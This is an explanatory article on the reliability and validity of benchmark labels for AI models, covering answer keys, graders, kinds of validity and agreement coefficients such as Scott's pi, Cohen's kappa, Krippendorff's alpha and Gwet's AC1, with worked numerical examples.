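# Reliability and validity of benchmark labels for general-purpose AI models

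## What benchmark labels are and what it means to trust them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to an artificial intelligence (AI) model to measure what it can do. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and customers, regulators and other researchers use them to compare models. Every result depends on labels. A label is a judgement attached to a task or to a model's output, such as the correct option for a question, a rating of an essay, or a pass or fail for a piece of code. Labels are produced by people or programs and are sometimes wrong.

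Reliability is the degree to which labelling gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the degree to which labels and scores support the claims people make from them. Much of the work of checking a benchmark is needed because labels can be reliable without being valid.

### From an item to a score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with whatever decides if an output is correct. An invented multiple-choice example is "Which parts of the tongue can taste sweetness?", with the options (A) only the tip, (B) only the sides, (C) only the back and (D) the tip, the sides and the back. The answer key is the set of labels that the benchmark treats as correct, also known as gold labels, and in this example it is D. The grader is the procedure that compares the model's output with the key, in this case a short program that looks for a letter in the reply and checks whether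 it is D. A model that replies "the whole tongue" without giving a letter is correct but may still lose the point.

A free-text item has no single correct string. Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. The item's author writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points: two if the reply warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, one if it tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, and one if it names a safer painkiller to ask about. Three points are enough to pass. An annotator, a person or model that assigns labels, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. The label applies only to that reply, so every new reply needs a new judgement. Two annotators could easily differ on whether "be careful with that combination" counts as a warning about bleeding.

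Software grades coding tasks. An item might ask for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader runs the model's function on lists whose medians the author has worked out (2 for the list 3, 1, 2, and 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2) and records a pass if every result matches. If the author tested only lists of odd length, an incorrect function that always returns the middle number of the sorted list would pass. If the author added a test that expects 0 for an empty list, a rule not stated in the task, a correct function could fail. Either fault would make this a broken item, which is one whose key, wording or grader is faulty enough that a correct output can be marked wrong or a wrong output marked correct.

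The score is the share of items that the grader marks as right. Write $y_i$ for the model's output on item $i$, $k_i$ for the key, rubric or tests, and $g$ for the grader, which returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ items,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(y_i, k_i).$$

A model whose answers match the labels on 430 of 500 items scores 86%. This score equals the share of correct answers only if the labels and the grader have no errors, or if the errors cancel out.

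### Broad claims and hard items

A spam filter does one task, and anyone who reads email can label the messages used to test it. A general-purpose model is a single model that people use for many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, translating, programming and answering medical questions. Evaluating it relies more on labels than testing a spam filter does, partly because the claims made about it are much broader.

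*Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the leap from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability". Reasoning ability is a construct, a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from test items. In the chapter's examples, a "reasoning" benchmark might consist entirely of arithmetic word problems, and a "coding ability" benchmark might ask only for short Python functions, with no debugging, system design or code review. Even if every label in such a benchmark were correct, a high score would not justify the claim about the broader ability.

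Labels are also harder to check when the items are difficult. Most adults can check the answer to a grade-school sum, but few can check a proof in topology or judge whether a reply about a rare drug interaction is safe. As benchmark makers write harder items to keep up with better models, fewer people can notice a wrong label, sometimes not many beyond the item's author and a few colleagues.

Benchmark makers usually respond by hiring experts. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, warn that experts make mistakes too and that their labels need the same scrutiny as any others. They trace some of the overconfidence in experts to the early days of crowdsourcing, when a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues found that crowds of paid online workers produced results similar to linguists' results. Many researchers who adopted the method treated the linguists' labels as perfect, though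 the linguists had never claimed they were.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

The most useful vocabulary for these problems predates modern AI and comes from content analysis, a method in which people called coders sort passages of text into categories according to written instructions. *Content Analysis*, a textbook by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, first appeared in 1980. It covers reliability and validity in separate chapters, which begin on pages 277 and 361 of the fourth edition (2019).

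Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* distinguishes three kinds of reliability by the errors each can expose. It condenses the reliability chapter for users of a text-coding program.

Stability, the weakest form of reliability, means that the same annotator gives the same labels when labelling the same material again. A pharmacist who graded fifty replies to the warfarin question in March could grade them again in April without looking at her earlier marks. Differences between the two sets of grades would reveal carelessness or an unclear rubric, but if she misread the rubric the same way both times, the comparison would not show it.

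Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is the degree to which independent annotators reach the same labels from the same written instructions. For example, three pharmacists might grade the fifty replies separately. Their disagreements would reflect both each person's own inconsistency and the differences between people, so this test is stricter than checking whether one person grades consistently.

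Accuracy is how closely the labels match a trusted standard. It is the strongest of the three measures because it can expose a bias that all the annotators share. But trusted standards are rare, and if one existed for all the material, nobody would need to label it. A standard is therefore mostly useful for checking a small sample, and Krippendorff recommends relying on reproducibility.

For agreement to be evidence of reproducibility, he requires that annotators work without discussing the task with one another and rely only on the written instructions. Recruiting close acquaintances, giving thorough but undocumented training, and letting annotators settle doubts by consensus all raise agreement, but the higher figure no longer indicates whether other people could reproduce the labels. The same problem affects benchmarks whose authors debate every item until they agree. The debate may well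 improve the answer key, but the resulting agreement isn't evidence that the labels are reproducible.

A model under test can also be inconsistent. Model consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answers when asked the same questions again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* lists separate causes of unstable rankings, including random sampling in how a model generates text, changes in prompt format, and disagreement among the people or models who judge the answers. If a model picks D on Monday and A on Tuesday while the answer key stays at D, the label is stable and the model is inconsistent. If two pharmacists grade the same saved reply differently, the inconsistency is in the labelling, because the reply has not changed. Running the model many times averages out its own variation but does not make an ambiguous rubric any clearer.

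When a model does the labelling, its consistency and the stability of the labels are the same thing. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) therefore requires, in its checklist for measures of social concepts, a chance-corrected agreement statistic for human annotation and either repeated runs or trials with reworded prompts for model-based instruments.

### Kinds of validity

Krippendorff separates reliability from validity in his encyclopedia entry *Validity*: "Replicability says nothing about what data are about." In *Content Analysis* he distinguishes face validity, social validity and empirical validity, and he sorts the empirical evidence by its source. A hypothetical benchmark can illustrate all of these. It has 500 medical questions from textbooks, and its maker presents the score as a measure of clinical reasoning.

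Benchmark labels have face validity if they look plausible, for example if a practising doctor skimming a medical benchmark's questions and answer key would find them sensible. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) likens this to a "sniff test" and treats it as a prerequisite, because measurements that look implausible are unlikely to be valid in other respects. Passing the test proves little, since a common misconception also looks plausible.

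Social validity depends on whether the findings help answer a question the public cares about, such as whether a hospital should offer the model to patients. A related idea from educational testing, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on scores. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a safety benchmark that regulators adopt as a compliance test. Developers then tune their models to its items, and scores rise while the real risks remain.

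Some of the evidence for empirical validity comes from content, and Krippendorff divides this evidence into sampling validity and semantic validity. Sampling validity concerns whether the chosen material represents the whole that it stands for. For example, 500 textbook questions may not represent the problems that doctors meet, which include patients who have several illnesses and only partly remember their medical histories. Semantic validity concerns whether the categories match what the material means to the people who use it, such as whether pharmacists would call a reply safe when the rubric counts it as "safe advice". If the rubric defined safe advice as any reply containing the words "ask your doctor", annotators would agree almost perfectly, but a reply that recommended a dangerous dose before adding the phrase would pass.

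Other evidence comes from the internal structure of the procedure. A procedure has structural validity if its rules for turning labels into a conclusion fit what people know about the subject. The imagined benchmark gives one point per question, but ten correct diagnoses of the common cold do not make up for a missed heart attack. A procedure has functional validity if it has worked in practice. For the imagined benchmark, that depends on whether examinations scored this way have separated competent doctors from incompetent ones, and whether that record with students also holds for AI models.

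The remaining evidence comes from how scores relate to other variables. Scores have correlative validity if they rise and fall with other measures of clinical reasoning, and less closely with measures of something else, such as memory for drug names. The Stanford chapter applies the same logic to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). If both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and GSM8K scores should track MATH scores more closely than they track scores on tests of common sense. Scores have predictive validity if they forecast something not yet observed. A model might score 95% on the textbook questions and still be of little use in a clinic, where the information is noisy and ambiguous.

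Other sources categorize validity differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, has seven "lenses" of validity, and the Stanford chapter has five forms of evidence. These differences in naming matter less than a point the chapter takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, that validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself. The same 86% can be good evidence that a model answers textbook questions but poor evidence that it reasons like a clinician.

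### Agreement and error

Unreliable labels limit validity, and for items with exactly one correct label a little arithmetic gives the size of the limit. Let two annotators label the same items. Wherever they differ, at least one of them is wrong. If $d$ is the share of items on which they differ, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are their error rates, then

$$e_A + e_B \ge d.$$

Two annotators who differ on 100 of 500 items have made at least 100 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 10%. It is impossible to tell from their labels alone who made which error. An answer key from either annotator would be a poor basis for ranking two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

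Reliable labels can still be wrong. When $d$ is zero, the two error rates are equal but can have any value from 0 to 100%. For example, school diagrams showed sweetness at the tip of the tongue for generations. Annotators who remember the diagram will independently choose option A for the tongue item, and will choose it again if asked later. The labels are then perfectly stable and reproducible, but the key is wrong, so a model loses a point for answering D and gains one for repeating the misconception. The Stanford chapter on reliability illustrates this with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Annotators share mistakes because they learned from the same textbook, found the same web page, or read the same misleading instruction.

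Comparing labels with a key does not solve the problem if the key also consists of human judgements. *How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to analysing text as social and cultural data, observes that researchers sometimes present a match with human labels as proof of validity. It argues that, without an objective way to determine the right answer, such a match is better evidence of reliability than of validity.

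A benchmark with correct labels can also mislead. The Stanford chapter on validity describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its makers copied the items from a well-known programming tutorial website, and the highest-scoring models are the ones that trained on that website. The presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. The chapter uses psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity, which requires that the construct being measured exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. In the contaminated benchmark, memorised solutions cause the differences, so the scores are not a valid measure of coding ability even if every label is correct.

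*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* disputes the rule that validity requires agreement. It argues that some texts are ambiguous and that careful readers will disagree about them in a repeatable way. This disagreement is a property of the text, so counting it as error misdescribes the text. The argument challenges the assumption behind the inequality above, that each item has exactly one correct label. That assumption is safe for the typical task but may be false for a criterion such as "the reply is respectful". Where it is false, an answer key that allows only one label per item will mark some defensible outputs wrong.

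### From coded texts to answer keys

Krippendorff built his framework for people who describe texts. If the instructions define a hostile tone and independent readers apply the definition alike, there is little left for them to get wrong. But many benchmark items concern something outside the instructions, such as physiology or arithmetic, and an experiment or a calculation can show that annotators are wrong however many of them agree. Krippendorff's conditions are also harder to meet for such items. He wants coders whose qualifications are common enough that one can replace another, but few people are qualified to label an item at the edge of a specialism, and they may have studied under the same teachers.

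Benchmark labels are also used differently from labels in content analysis, which are the data that researchers study. Benchmark labels become part of an instrument for measuring something else, and Welty and colleagues use metrology, the science of measurement, to work out what follows from this. A physicist who reports a length also reports the instrument's precision (how much repeated readings vary) and its resolution (the smallest difference it can detect). AI researchers commonly compare two systems on a benchmark without asking whether the benchmark can detect a difference as small as the one they found.

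Welty and colleagues use the example of WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10, with at least 13 raters per pair. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.59. The ratings for a pair had an average standard deviation of 1.7 points, which the paper calls low precision. Welty and colleagues then collected new ratings from 50 online workers, again with 13 per pair. The average ratings in the two versions correlated at 0.87, and alpha was still 0.59 even though some labels had gone out of date. The average rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, and many of the other large changes also involved names of people whose fame or circumstances had changed.

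The team also re-examined four published systems for judging word similarity. The systems' correlations with the average ratings ranged from 0.739 to 0.841, which seemed to rank them clearly. When each system was compared with the 13 raters separately, its average correlation was between 0.50 and 0.56, and each system's correlations varied more between raters than the averages varied between systems. Significance tests found no difference in any of the six pairs of systems, and the team concluded that WS353 cannot measure the differences between them. That conclusion is probably too strong. The reported figures are consistent with a test that treats each system's 13 correlations as an independent sample, even though all four systems were compared with the same 13 raters. A paired test, which compares the systems rater by rater, might have found differences. The systems also ranked in the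 same order on two new collections of ratings. The team's broader criticism still holds, because the original comparisons ignored variation between raters.

Metrologists hold that the true value of a quantity is unknowable. Welty and colleagues apply this to labels, arguing that a majority vote or an average rating is not the truth, so comparing against it does not measure accuracy. They recommend reporting how repeatable and reproducible the ratings are, along with evidence of validity, a concept they take from psychometrics because metrology does not define it. Their argument applies well to word similarity, since no fact determines how alike "money" and "cash" are, but poorly to the median of four numbers. A benchmark may contain both kinds of item, and they need different checks. The median can be checked by calculation, and the question about the tongue against physiology. Pharmacists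 have to judge whether a reply warned the warfarin patient clearly enough, and the result should include the spread of their judgements.

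## Collecting independent labels and computing agreement

To find out whether labels are reproducible, benchmark makers have several people label the same items, usually only a sample, and measure how often they agree. The standard procedure, described in *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017), is to write guidelines, test them on a sample with several annotators, revise and retest until agreement is good enough, and then have a single annotator label each remaining item. Agreement on the sample is therefore used to estimate the reliability of labels that no second annotator checks. This estimate can be misleading if the annotators influenced one another, if the sample differed from the remaining items, or if much of the agreement was due to chance.

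### Conditions for reliability data

Annotators need written instructions that stay fixed during the test. In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio note that researchers often add rules as new problems come up during labelling. The early and late items then follow different instructions, and the agreement score doesn't measure the reliability of either version. Researchers can revise the instructions between rounds if they test each new version on a fresh sample, because annotators who see the old items again may remember what they decided.

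The annotators should also be interchangeable, meaning that another team could recruit people like them. Pharmacists with two years of hospital practice would qualify, but the three people who designed the benchmark would not. Krippendorff asks for at least three annotators, and Artstein and Poesio explain that with only two, both are more likely to share the same odd reading of the guidelines.

Repeated runs of one language model are not independent annotators. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026) had three models classify 1,126 arguments three times each and computed agreement over all nine labels per argument. Nine of the 36 pairs of labels for each argument compare a model with itself. Those pairs measure stability, and they probably raised the overall figure above what one run of each model would have given.

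*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) adds two conditions. The items should be independent of one another. Ten questions about one patient record are not independent, because an annotator who misreads the record may get all ten wrong. The items should also be a random sample, or close to one, of the material the agreement figure is meant to describe. If a benchmark covers law, medicine and physics, agreement on a sample of physics items is little evidence of agreement on the legal ones.

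A sample is no longer random if hard cases are discarded from it. Suppose two annotators agree on 76 of 80 easy items and 10 of 20 hard ones, which is 86% of the sample. If the benchmark maker removes the hard items as "unclear", agreement rises to 95%, but that figure is correct only if the benchmark leaves out such items too.

### Consultation and suggested labels

Discussion between annotators raises agreement without making the labels more reproducible. Two pharmacists working separately might agree on 80 of 100 replies. If they then discuss the other 20 and one of them gives way on 15, agreement rises to 95. A new pair of pharmacists with the same rubric would probably still agree on about 80. A benchmark maker who wants the discussion anyway can save each annotator's original labels before it starts and compute agreement from those.

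Showing annotators a model's suggested label has a similar effect, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that each annotator accepts the suggestion without checking on a random share $s$ of the items and otherwise judges alone. Suppose also that an annotator's own judgement matches the model's as often as it matches a colleague's, at a rate $a$. Two annotators then agree whenever both accept the suggestion, and at rate $a$ the rest of the time:

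$$\text{agreement} = s^2 + (1 - s^2)\,a.$$

With $a = 0.80$ and $s = 0.5$, agreement rises from 80% to 85%, although the annotators are no better at the task. If both accept suggestions on the same half of the items, perhaps because those items look routine, agreement rises to 90%. A wrong suggestion can also put the same error into both sets of labels, and comparing them will not reveal it. A benchmark maker who wants a model's help can avoid the problem by collecting the human labels before showing the suggestions.

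### Percent agreement and chance

The simplest measure is observed agreement, $A_o$, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its value depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. Two people who label at random agree half the time if they have two equally likely labels and a third of the time if they have three. If they have two labels and each calls a random 95% of items "safe", they agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of them.

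Artstein gives an extreme case from a project that marked passages about gene renaming. Only about 200 of more than 19,000 words and symbols belonged to such passages. Two annotators who each marked 200 words with no overlap would still agree on about 98% of the text.

Most agreement coefficients correct for chance in the same way. If $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then $1 - A_e$ is the most that annotators could achieve beyond chance, and $A_o - A_e$ is what they did achieve. The coefficient is the ratio of the two:

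$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

It is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. The coefficients differ in how they define $A_e$.

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954) assumes that every available label is equally likely, so with $k$ labels $A_e = 1/k$. Offering labels that nobody uses therefore inflates S. If annotators agree on 70% of items with two labels, S is 0.40. With two unused labels added to the instructions, the same data would give $(0.70 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60$.

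### Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa

Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa estimate chance from the labels that annotators actually used. Pi pools both annotators' labels and asks how often two random draws from that common pool would match. Write $p_k$ for the share of all labels that are $k$:

$$A_e^{\pi} = \sum_k p_k^2.$$

Kappa keeps the annotators apart. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of label $k$ in each annotator's own work, then

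$$A_e^{\kappa} = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}.$$

Artstein and Poesio compare pi and kappa using an example in which two annotators label 100 dialogue utterances as statements or requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and "request" for 50, so observed agreement is $A_o = 0.70$. One annotator uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. Pi uses the pooled share of "statement" labels, 0.35, so expected agreement is $0.35^2 + 0.65^2 = 0.545$ and pi is 0.341. Kappa uses each annotator's own shares, so expected agreement is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ and kappa is 0.348.

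The gap between pi and kappa is tiny here, but it grows when one annotator is stricter than the other. For example, two pairs of pharmacists might each agree on 60 of 100 replies. In the first pair, both pharmacists call 50 replies safe, and their 40 disagreements go equally in both directions. Pi and kappa are both 0.20. In the second pair, a lenient pharmacist calls 70 replies safe and a strict one calls 30 safe, so in all 40 disagreements only the lenient pharmacist calls the reply safe. Pi is still 0.20, but kappa is 0.31.

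Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious fault, because systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliable labels and should not raise the coefficient. Artstein and Poesio partly defend kappa. They compare the annotators to two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". The two seldom agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. Kappa is therefore informative about the items on which these particular annotators agreed. But a benchmark maker who will give the remaining items to other annotators needs to know how well the procedure works for any annotator, and Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for this.

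### Fleiss' kappa for three or more annotators

With three annotators, an item can have partial agreement. Fleiss' kappa measures this by counting pairs. If $c$ annotators label an item and $n_{ik}$ of them give item $i$ the label $k$, then the agreement on that item is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{c(c-1)} \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik} - 1).$$

If three annotators answer A, A and B, one of their three pairs agrees, so $A_i = 1/3$. Averaging $A_i$ over the items gives $A_o$. For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled the labels of all annotators, squared each label's share and summed the results, as in Scott's pi. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa therefore generalises pi, not Cohen's kappa. A report that gives only "kappa" is ambiguous between the two kappas.

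Fleiss' formula requires the same number of labels for every item. Annotation projects often don't have this, because annotators leave, run out of time or skip items.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha allows missing labels and any number of annotators. It sets the disagreement found in the labels, $D_o$, against the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

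In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) computes observed and expected disagreement from a coincidence matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of labels occurs on the same item.

Suppose that three annotators label four items with A or B, and one annotator skips the third item.

| Item | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
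| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | B | – |
| 4 | B | B | B |

Every item with at least two labels contributes to the agreement calculation. An item with $m$ labels has $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of labels from different annotators, and each pair gets a weight of $1/(m-1)$. The weights for the item add up to $m$, so each label counts once, however many annotators labelled the item.

Item 1 has six A–A pairs, each with weight 1/2, and adds 3 to the A–A cell. Item 2 has two A–A pairs, two A–B pairs and two B–A pairs, and adds 1 to each corresponding cell. Item 3 has only two labels, so its two B–B pairs each have weight 1 and together add 2 to the B–B cell. Item 4 adds 3 to the B–B cell.

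| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The table accounts for 11 pairable labels, five A and six B. The two cells off the diagonal hold the disagreements, so $D_o = 2/11$. To find the expected disagreement, imagine putting all 11 labels in a bag and drawing two without putting the first one back. The chance that they differ is $D_e = (5 \times 6 + 6 \times 5)/(11 \times 10) = 60/110$. Then

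$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{2/11}{60/110} = 1 - \frac{10 \times 2}{60} = 0.667.$$

To use Fleiss' kappa, the benchmark maker would have to drop item 3. For the remaining three items, Fleiss' kappa is 0.55 and alpha is 0.60. Alpha is higher because Fleiss' formula in effect puts the first label back in the bag before drawing the second, which slightly overstates chance agreement in a small sample. As the number of labels grows, alpha for unordered labels approaches Fleiss' kappa, and with two annotators it approaches Scott's pi. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, mistakenly equates two-annotator alpha with Cohen's kappa, which, unlike alpha, does not pool the annotators' labels.

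Missing labels can still bias alpha. An item with a single label forms no pairs, so it drops out of the calculation. If annotators skip items they find hard, the hardest ones may end up with one label or none, and alpha will be too high for the same reason as when a benchmark maker discards them. Requiring annotators to choose an option such as "cannot decide" instead of skipping an item at least leaves a record of those items.

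### Ordered and numerical labels

If annotators rate replies from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha can take this into account through a distance function, written $\delta_{ck}^2$, which sets how much a disagreement between labels $c$ and $k$ counts. Let $o_{ck}$ be the entry for $c$ and $k$ in the coincidence matrix, $n_c$ the total for label $c$, and $n$ the number of pairable labels. Then

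$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,k} o_{ck}\,\delta_{ck}^2, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c,k} n_c n_k\,\delta_{ck}^2.$$

For nominal labels, which have no order, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. The calculation above used this distance. For interval labels, where the steps between numbers are equal, it is the squared difference:

$$\delta_{ck}^2 = (c - k)^2.$$

A gap of four points therefore counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

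Ordinal labels have an order but no fixed step size, as with "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". Krippendorff measures the distance between two such ranks by counting how many of the labels in the data lie between them, including half of those at each end:

$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2.$$

In Krippendorff's example, four annotators use ranks 1 to 5 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times, respectively. The distance between ranks 1 and 2 is $9/2 + 13/2 = 11$, or 121 when squared. Ranks 4 and 5 are rarer, so the distance between them is 4, or 16 when squared. Confusing two adjacent ranks therefore counts as a larger disagreement when annotators use those ranks often. Alpha for these data is 0.743 with nominal distance, 0.815 with ordinal distance and 0.849 with interval distance.

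The effect can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff analyse data in which five people rated 40 newspaper articles, on a four-point scale, for how likely each made a political challenger's victory seem. Most disagreements were one step apart, and alpha was 0.76 with the ordinal distance but 0.48 with the nominal one. Researchers can also define their own distances, for instance to compare sets of labels, but Artstein and Poesio warn that different reasonable distances give different values for the same data. The choice is convincing only if the benchmark maker made it before seeing the results.

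### When one label dominates

Chance-corrected agreement can differ between two samples with the same raw agreement, which surprises many people who use it. For example, suppose two pharmacists label 100 replies as safe or unsafe. They agree on 92 and disagree on eight, with four disagreements in each direction. The 92 agreements could be 90 safe and two unsafe in a skewed sample, or 46 of each in a balanced one.

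In the skewed version each pharmacist calls 94 replies safe, so expected agreement is $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29.$$

In the balanced version expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is $(0.92 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.84$.

| Measure | Skewed (90 and 2) | Balanced (46 and 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Bennett's S | 0.84 | 0.84 |
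| Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Researchers call this drop the kappa paradox, and the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, the measure in the last row, in response to it. The table shows that switching from kappa to alpha does not prevent the drop, although James rates kappa's sensitivity to imbalance as high and alpha's as moderate.

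The problem is common in benchmark papers. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two criteria, although the raters agreed on 13 of 14 cases for one and on all 14 for the other. For the first criterion, kappa is 0 if one rater gave every case the same score. For the second, kappa cannot be 0. It is 1 if the raters used more than one score and undefined if they used only one, because expected agreement is then also 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. A sample in which every case received the same score provides no evidence about whether the raters can tell one score from another, and it would have been better to report kappa as undefined.

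Ratings on a scale show the same pattern when nearly all of them fall in a narrow range. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by 0.46 points on average, and 92% of the pairs were within one point, but alpha was −0.043. The annotators rated the justifications similarly overall, but their scores did not reliably distinguish better justifications from worse ones.

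### The dispute over AC1

AC1 uses the same general formula as kappa with a different chance term. For $K$ labels with pooled shares $p_k$, it is

$$A_e^{AC1} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k p_k(1 - p_k).$$

AC1's chance-agreement term is largest when all labels are equally common and shrinks as one label becomes dominant, the opposite of the corresponding term in pi. In the skewed sample it is $2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.113$, so AC1 is $(0.92 - 0.113)/(1 - 0.113) = 0.91$.

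*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term can take any value from 0 to 1 when it should never exceed 0.5. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the AC1 term stays within this limit. The objection has intuitive appeal because the pharmacists read 90 replies and recognised them as safe, so it seems unfair to treat most of their agreement as possible luck. The comparison study, which covers diagnoses of personality disorders, also favours AC1 because AC1's values stay close to percent agreement. That is a weak argument, since chance correction is meant to depart from percent agreement where percent agreement misleads.

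Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. Labels are reliable if annotators can tell the categories apart, and when nearly everything is safe, annotators can reach high agreement by writing "safe" without reading. The test is whether they find the same rare cases. Let $\delta$ be the share of items that both annotators give the rare label and $\varepsilon$ the share on which they disagree in each direction. When both are small, pi and kappa are close to

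$$\frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon},$$

which is the proportion of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. In the skewed sample this is $2/6$, or one in three. Each pharmacist called six replies unsafe, and they had only two of these in common.

In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) tested the coefficients on simulated labels. When annotators drew each label at random, with an 80% chance of "yes", a pi-type coefficient averaged about 0 and AC1 averaged 0.53. By the same calculation, two people who called 6% of replies unsafe at random would have an expected AC1 of 0.87, so the pharmacists' observed 0.91 is barely above what guessing would produce.

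AC1 also depends on labels that nobody uses. In a small worked example, Menzner and Leidner had three annotators look for 31 types of bias in four news sentences, and the annotators never used 20 of the types. AC1 was 0.90 with all 31 types and 0.65 with only the 11 they used. The pi-type coefficient was 0.23 both times. Because the annotators used each label so seldom, AC1 with all 31 types could not have been lower than 0.83, however badly they disagreed. A long rubric in which most criteria rarely apply would create the same problem.

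Menzner and Leidner hold that the coefficients measure different things and that researchers should choose one before seeing which gives the best figure. They do not conclude that AC1 is wrong. They cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they agree that unanimous absences can be informative, as when an engineer checks an item on an aircraft inspection list and leaves its box unticked.

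Even so, AC1 is a poor main measure of whether annotators can distinguish labels, because they can get a high value by guessing. Percent agreement already indicates how many labels might be wrong, which is the other thing people usually want to know. The pharmacists disagree on eight replies in both versions of the sample, so by the inequality in the previous section their average error rate is at least 4% in both. In the skewed version, though, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe replies would depend on a handful of labels, most of which the two pharmacists disagree on.

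*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in videos, shows how reporting AC1 without kappa or alpha can hide poor agreement on the less common result. A second annotator repeated its quality checks, most of which had the result "acceptable". For surgical videos, agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If each check had only two possible results, these figures imply a Scott's pi of between about 0.1 and 0.3, allowing for rounding, so the two annotators may have agreed on very few of the unacceptable cases. The paper also describes its AC1 values with a verbal scale designed for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this because the two coefficients are not comparable.

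A benchmark maker with skewed labels can avoid most of the dispute by reporting the full table of counts, or at least percent agreement, the frequency of each label and the agreement on each label. If rare labels matter, it is better to collect a second sample with more of them. The report should list that sample's results separately, because a change in prevalence alone can move kappa from 0.29 to 0.84.

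### Choosing a coefficient

Krippendorff's alpha is a sensible default for most benchmark labels because one formula covers unordered, ordered and numerical labels, even when some are missing. Other measures suit particular cases.

| Labels and annotators | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Unordered labels, two annotators, none missing | Scott's pi or nominal alpha |
| Unordered labels, same number of annotators for every item | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha |
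| Some labels missing | Alpha |
| Ordered ratings | Ordinal alpha, or weighted kappa for two annotators |
| Numerical ratings | Interval alpha or intraclass correlation |
| Two particular annotators whose habits are of interest | Cohen's kappa |
| Several labels per item, as in a rubric | Alpha for each label separately |
| Passages that annotators mark in a text | Overlap between the marked passages, or gamma |
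| One label on nearly every item | Alpha with label counts, and AC1 only as an addition |

Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. James distinguishes versions for a single rating and for the average of several, and the second is right for a benchmark whose labels are average ratings. Gamma measures agreement in tasks where annotators choose both where a passage begins and ends and how to label it. Ordinary correlation is unsuitable as a measure of agreement because two annotators' ratings can correlate perfectly even when one annotator always scores two points higher.

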